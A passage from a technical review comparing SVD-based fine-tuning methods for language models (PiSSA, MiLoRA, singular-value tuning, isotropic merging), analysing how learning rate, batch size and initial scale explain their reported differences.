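The product BA is then the sum of the top r modes. They subtract it from W and freeze the remainder, so the model's function is unchanged when training of A and B begins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) do the same with the bottom r modes in *MiLoRA*. They argue that training should leave the large modes alone because these hold the essential pretrained knowledge, while the small ones hold noisy or rare information.

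Both groups fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics questions with worked answers, and tested it on GSM8K. Meng and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples, while Wang and colleagues trained on all 395,000 three times.

| Study | Learning rate | Batch size | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 0.00002 | 128 | 42.3 | 53.1 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.0003 | 16 | 60.6 | 58.2 | 63.5 |

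PiSSA also beat LoRA on Mistral-7B (72.9 to 67.7) and Gemma-7B (77.9 to 74.9). On eight commonsense tests with LLaMA-2-7B, MiLoRA averaged 79.2, compared with 77.6 for LoRA and 73.8 for PiSSA.

Each group also compared different starting modes in its own set-up. Meng and colleagues got the lowest training loss and the highest accuracy from the largest modes in all three models. Wang and colleagues got GSM8K scores of 60.7 from the largest modes, 63.2 from randomly chosen ones and 64.0 from the smallest. The two groups got opposite results, in one case with the same model and training set.

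The learning rate is the most obvious possible explanation, because the starting singular values also set the size of the first training steps. Both groups trained with AdamW, which at first changes every trainable number by about the learning rate, regardless of its gradient's size. Changing B by a fixed amount changes BA in proportion to the length of A's rows, which is √σ. In a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the largest 64 singular values average about 1.93σ̃ and the smallest 64 about 0.012σ̃. The first step would therefore change the weights about 13 times as much when training starts from the top modes as when it starts from the bottom ones. PiSSA would do comparatively well at learning rates too low for the other methods, and badly at rates that suit them.

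Wang and colleagues confirmed part of this by running all three methods under both sets of hyperparameters, with rank 128 and one pass over 100,000 examples. With PiSSA's settings, PiSSA scored 51.3 on GSM8K, LoRA 41.5 and MiLoRA 40.0. With Wang and colleagues' settings, MiLoRA scored 58.6, LoRA 56.6 and PiSSA 51.3. They concluded that MiLoRA is better when the hyperparameters are appropriate, but they hadn't tuned the learning rate for PiSSA.

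### What remains after tuning

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 had reported results at a fixed learning rate. In their own experiments, they tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The table gives some of their scores for Gemma-3-1B at rank 128, averaged over GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics test.

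| Setting | LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 128, learning rate 0.00002 (as in *PiSSA*) | 7.0 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Batch 16, learning rate 0.00036 (close to *MiLoRA*) | 19.9 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| Best setting for each method | 20.5 | 20.7 | 20.6 |

PiSSA scores highest at its published settings but clearly trails near MiLoRA's. When each method uses its best settings, the differences between methods are smaller than the variation between repeated runs (standard deviations of about 0.7 to 0.8 points). In experiments on other models with up to 13 billion parameters, the tuned methods also scored within two points of each other.

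Lee and colleagues also measured the sharpest curvature of the loss with respect to A and B at the start of training. In the query matrices of Qwen3-0.6B, it was about ten times LoRA's value for PiSSA and about twice LoRA's value for MiLoRA. High curvature requires small steps, and PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's. Some of this curvature comes from the starting scale alone, because the curvature with respect to B grows with the squared length of A's rows, which is σ in PiSSA. Even an unimportant direction would therefore have high curvature if its starting singular value were large.

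Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, also compared the methods with tuned learning rates and found a larger role for batch size. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on the same mathematics data for one pass, searching for the learning rate anew at every batch size. PiSSA beat MiLoRA with large batches but lost to it with small ones, which again matches the settings each original paper used. Ordinary LoRA scored highest when all three methods used their best batch size. A method that makes fast early progress may well have an advantage with large batches, because they give fewer updates. One pass over 100,000 examples gives 6,250 updates with a batch size of 16 and 781 with a batch size of 128.

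*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that variants with stronger gradients beat LoRA at low learning rates, and that their lead shrinks as LoRA approaches its peak performance. This pattern isn't specific to the SVD, since one of these variants is LoRA+, which only raises B's learning rate to 16 times A's.

Small differences related to rank remained after tuning. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.7 points on mathematics at ranks up to 32 and led by 0.2 to 0.3 points at ranks 128 and 256. MiLoRA tended to do the opposite. The gap at low ranks may be real, but it is evidence against the common reading. If the top few modes were the best ones to train, PiSSA's advantage should be largest when it can train only a few.

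The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain the original gains, because LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA train the same number at a given rank r. However, a PiSSA or MiLoRA update is the final BA minus the starting BA, so its rank can be up to 2r, while a LoRA update has rank at most r. Wang and colleagues also set the scaling factor α to 2r for LoRA and r for the other two, so the multiplier on the update differed too.

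A cleaner comparison would give all starting directions the same scale. One could set B = √s·U and A = √s·Vᵀ, with the same s for the top, bottom and random modes, and subtract s·UVᵀ from the frozen matrix W to cancel the initial BA. Any difference that remained after tuning the learning rate would come from the directions.

### Modes that carry an ability and modes worth changing

A direction can be essential to what a model already does without being a good one to train. Suppose that two directions have singular values of 10 and 0.1, and that changing either value raises the loss on the old task by half the square of the change. Deleting the first direction raises the loss by 50, and deleting the second raises it by 0.005. Now suppose that the loss on a new task has the same form, but is lowest at values of 10.5 and 0.6. Training either direction to its new value lowers the new task's loss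 by 0.125 and raises the old task's loss by 0.125. The effect of deletion depends on the size of the singular value, because deletion moves it all the way to zero. Fine-tuning usually moves it a short way, and the gain depends on how far the present value is from the best one for the new task.

Small modes can also be useful for adding new behavior. Raising a singular value from 0.1 to 5 makes the layer respond strongly to an input direction it had almost ignored, without changing the large modes. This can still disturb old tasks if their inputs are strong along that direction.

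PiSSA and MiLoRA use the chosen modes only to set where training starts, so neither method confines the update to those modes. Wang and colleagues considered forcing MiLoRA's update to stay perpendicular to the large modes but decided to guide it only through the starting point. With enough training, both methods may reach equally good updates from different starting points, which would explain why their tuned scores are so close.

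The starting point affects which directions training changes. Wang and colleagues projected W, the query matrix in layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7B, onto the top 64 input and output directions of each method's update and measured the norm of the result. It was 17.6 for PiSSA, 1.9 for MiLoRA and 1.8 for LoRA, compared with 1.5 for random directions and a maximum possible value of 43.6. PiSSA therefore kept changing directions in which W was already strong. MiLoRA's updates aligned more with the bottom singular vectors, especially in the MLP.

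PiSSA also changed the model's original predictions more than LoRA or MiLoRA did. Wang and colleagues measured forgetting on Wikipedia text as the cross-entropy between the original model's predicted probabilities and the fine-tuned model's, and got 2.54 for MiLoRA, 3.24 for LoRA and 6.07 for PiSSA. The cross-entropy can't fall below the original model's uncertainty about the next token, so the ratios between these numbers mean little, but the order of the three methods is clear.

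The size of the update may explain MiLoRA's result. In the same query matrix, the strongest 64 modes of MiLoRA's update had a norm equal to 46% of W's, compared with 70% for LoRA. Size is harder to credit for PiSSA's forgetting, because PiSSA's figure was 57%, also below LoRA's. This is some evidence that changing the leading directions does more damage per unit of change, but it comes from one matrix and leaves out up to 64 weaker modes of PiSSA's update. All three methods also ran at a learning rate about 15 times the one Meng and colleagues chose for PiSSA. Comparing forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task, with each method's learning rate tuned, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

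The most direct test of which directions matter would train only within chosen directions, as Yu and colleagues did with the leading ones. For comparison, it would also train equally large blocks within the smallest directions and within random ones.

Weight-space size is clearly the right guide for one use of PiSSA, which is reducing rounding error. To save memory, engineers often store the frozen weights in a 4-bit format, whose rounding errors grow with the spread of the numbers. PiSSA first moves the large modes into A and B, which stay at full precision, so the remaining frozen matrix has a narrower spread. At rank 128, this cut the rounding error in LLaMA-2-7B, measured by the sum of the error matrix's singular values, by an average of 10.7%. When Meng and colleagues repeated the split and the rounding five times, the reduction rose to 19.4%.

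### Training only the singular values

Sun, Cetin and Tang (2025), in *Transformer-Squared*, apply singular-value fine-tuning to language models by learning one multiplier z for each singular value:

W′ = U(Σ·diag(z))Vᵀ

With one multiplier per singular value, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 4,096 trainable numbers. Reinforcement learning trains these multipliers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a penalty for moving far from the original model's predictions. On GSM8K, the score rose from 75.9 to 79.2 for Llama-3-8B, from 42.8 to 49.7 for Mistral-7B and from 85.3 to 88.3 for Llama-3-70B. The gains were smaller on a coding test and a science test, and Llama-3-70B did not improve on either.

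Changing only the singular values can therefore change what a language model does. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed them in the card-game models of Jin and colleagues, but it could also adjust millions of other numbers in each matrix.

Sun and colleagues report that their method beats LoRA, but in the main comparison they trained LoRA to imitate worked solutions rather than training it with rewards. In additional experiments on Llama-3-8B, they separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the method.

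| Method | Matrices trained | Objective | Trainable numbers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 75.9 |
| Singular values | Attention | Rewards | 0.16 million | 76.2 |
| LoRA | Attention | Rewards | 6.82 million | 57.9 |
| Singular values | Attention | Imitation | 0.16 million | 60.5 |
| LoRA | Attention | Imitation | 6.82 million | 77.2 |
| Singular values | Attention and MLP | Rewards | 0.58 million | 79.2 |

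Training the singular values works and LoRA collapses when the model learns from rewards, but the reverse happens when it learns by imitation. Sun and colleagues attribute LoRA's failure to unstable training, which persisted over a wide range of learning rates. LoRA also had 43 times as many trainable numbers, which may have contributed to the instability. A rank-one LoRA would be a closer match in size, since it trains 8,192 numbers in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Training the singular values in attention alone gained only 0.3 points, or about four of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so most of the improvement depended on the MLP.

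None of these runs shows that the singular vectors are particularly good directions to rescale. For a square matrix, W′ equals W·V·diag(z)·Vᵀ, which rescales the input along each vᵢ before applying W. Replacing V with a random rotation R gives W·R·diag(z)·Rᵀ, which has the same number of multipliers and also starts from the original model. If this version learned equally well, the success would be due to the small number of parameters rather than the SVD. VeFA, which rescales ordinary input coordinates, is the case where R is the identity matrix.

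The same change in a multiplier also has a larger effect on a larger singular value. Moving z from 1 to 1.01 changes a singular value of 10 by 0.1, but one of 0.1 by only 0.001. Training the multipliers might even mostly scale whole matrices up or down, as happened to the attention-output matrices of the reasoning models that He and Cao studied. Learning a single multiplier per matrix would show how much of the gain comes from this scaling.

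Sun and colleagues tested whether the order of the multipliers matters. They applied the multipliers learned on Llama to Mistral, matching singular values by rank, and then repeated this with the multipliers shuffled.

| Multipliers in Mistral-7B | MATH | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 43.3 | 71.8 |
| From Llama, in order | 12.0 | 45.1 | 72.0 |
| From Llama, shuffled | 10.5 | 40.2 | 70.8 |

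They describe the second row as positive transfer on two of three tasks. The gain is three of 164 problems on the coding test and about three of 1,172 questions on the science test. The shuffled multipliers did worse on all three tests, which is a more consistent result, but this could happen even if the two models' directions don't match. If training had changed the small singular values by larger percentages than the large ones, shuffling would apply some of those larger changes to the largest singular values, where they do more damage. Shuffling only among neighbouring ranks would keep the overall profile of changes and test whether individual ranks correspond.

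### Flattening the spectrum of merged updates

Model merging combines several fine-tuned copies of one model without further training. The simplest method, task arithmetic, adds up their weight updates, multiplies the sum by a scale factor chosen on validation data, and adds the result to the original weights. Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, also take the SVD of the summed update and replace every singular value with their average, keeping the singular vectors. They call this isotropic merging, and report that it substantially improves on task arithmetic and beats most other merging methods. Muon performs nearly the same operation on its momentum matrix at every training step.

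When updates for several tasks are added together, the singular values of the sum might not reflect how much each direction matters. Suppose that two similar tasks both need the update diag(1, 0) and a third needs diag(0, 1). The sum is diag(2, 1), and no scale factor makes it right for all three tasks. A factor of 0.5, for example, gives the third task only half the strength it needs. Flattening the singular values to their average turns the sum into diag(1.5, 1.5), and a factor of 2/3 then gives diag(1, 1), which works for every task. The first singular value was 2 because two tasks shared that direction, although each needed a strength of only 1.

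Marczak and colleagues' measurements fit this account. For each task, they calculated how much of its update lies within the main output directions of the summed update, and how much of the single-task model's accuracy gain the merged model kept. Under task arithmetic, the two correlated at 0.88. The updates for groups of similar tasks, such as reading digits, overlapped most with the sum, and the merged model kept most of the gains on those tasks. It kept less of the gains on more isolated tasks.

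Flattening can also amplify noise. If a single task produces the update diag(1, 0.1) and the second direction is mostly noise, flattening and rescaling gives diag(1, 1), which makes the noise ten times as strong. Flattening and rescaling the update of one fine-tuned model would therefore be a useful control. If accuracy fell for single-task models but rose for merged ones, the singular values would be meaningful within each task, and the problem would come from adding the updates together.

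Marczak and colleagues also report that flattening increases the overlap between each task and the merged update, but their definition of overlap almost guarantees this. They measure overlap with the merged update's main directions, counting as many as are needed to reproduce the update with an error of at most 5% of its norm. When all singular values are equal, a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix needs 1,022 directions. Nearly any matrix lies almost entirely within these, and a random one would score 0.999. The higher overlap is therefore not evidence for why the method works, though the higher accuracy is still evidence that it does.

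Marczak and colleagues choose the scale factor on validation data for the flattened update too, so overall size probably doesn't explain the benefit. But flattening both lowers the large singular values and raises the small ones. If a summed update has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, their average is 1.09, so flattening cuts the largest by 89% and raises the others by only 9%. The benefit might then come almost entirely from shrinking one dominant direction. Capping the large singular values in one run and raising the small ones in another, with a new scale factor each time, would separate the two effects. Goyal and Ramkumar separated similar effects for Muon and found that the benefit came from raising the small values, but a finished update may behave differently from a training step.

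Marczak and colleagues' extended method, designed for larger and more varied sets of tasks, still uses singular values to choose which shared directions to keep, but not to set how strongly to apply them. It keeps the top directions of the summed update and replaces the weakest ones with directions taken from individual tasks. It then gives the new set a flat spectrum as well.
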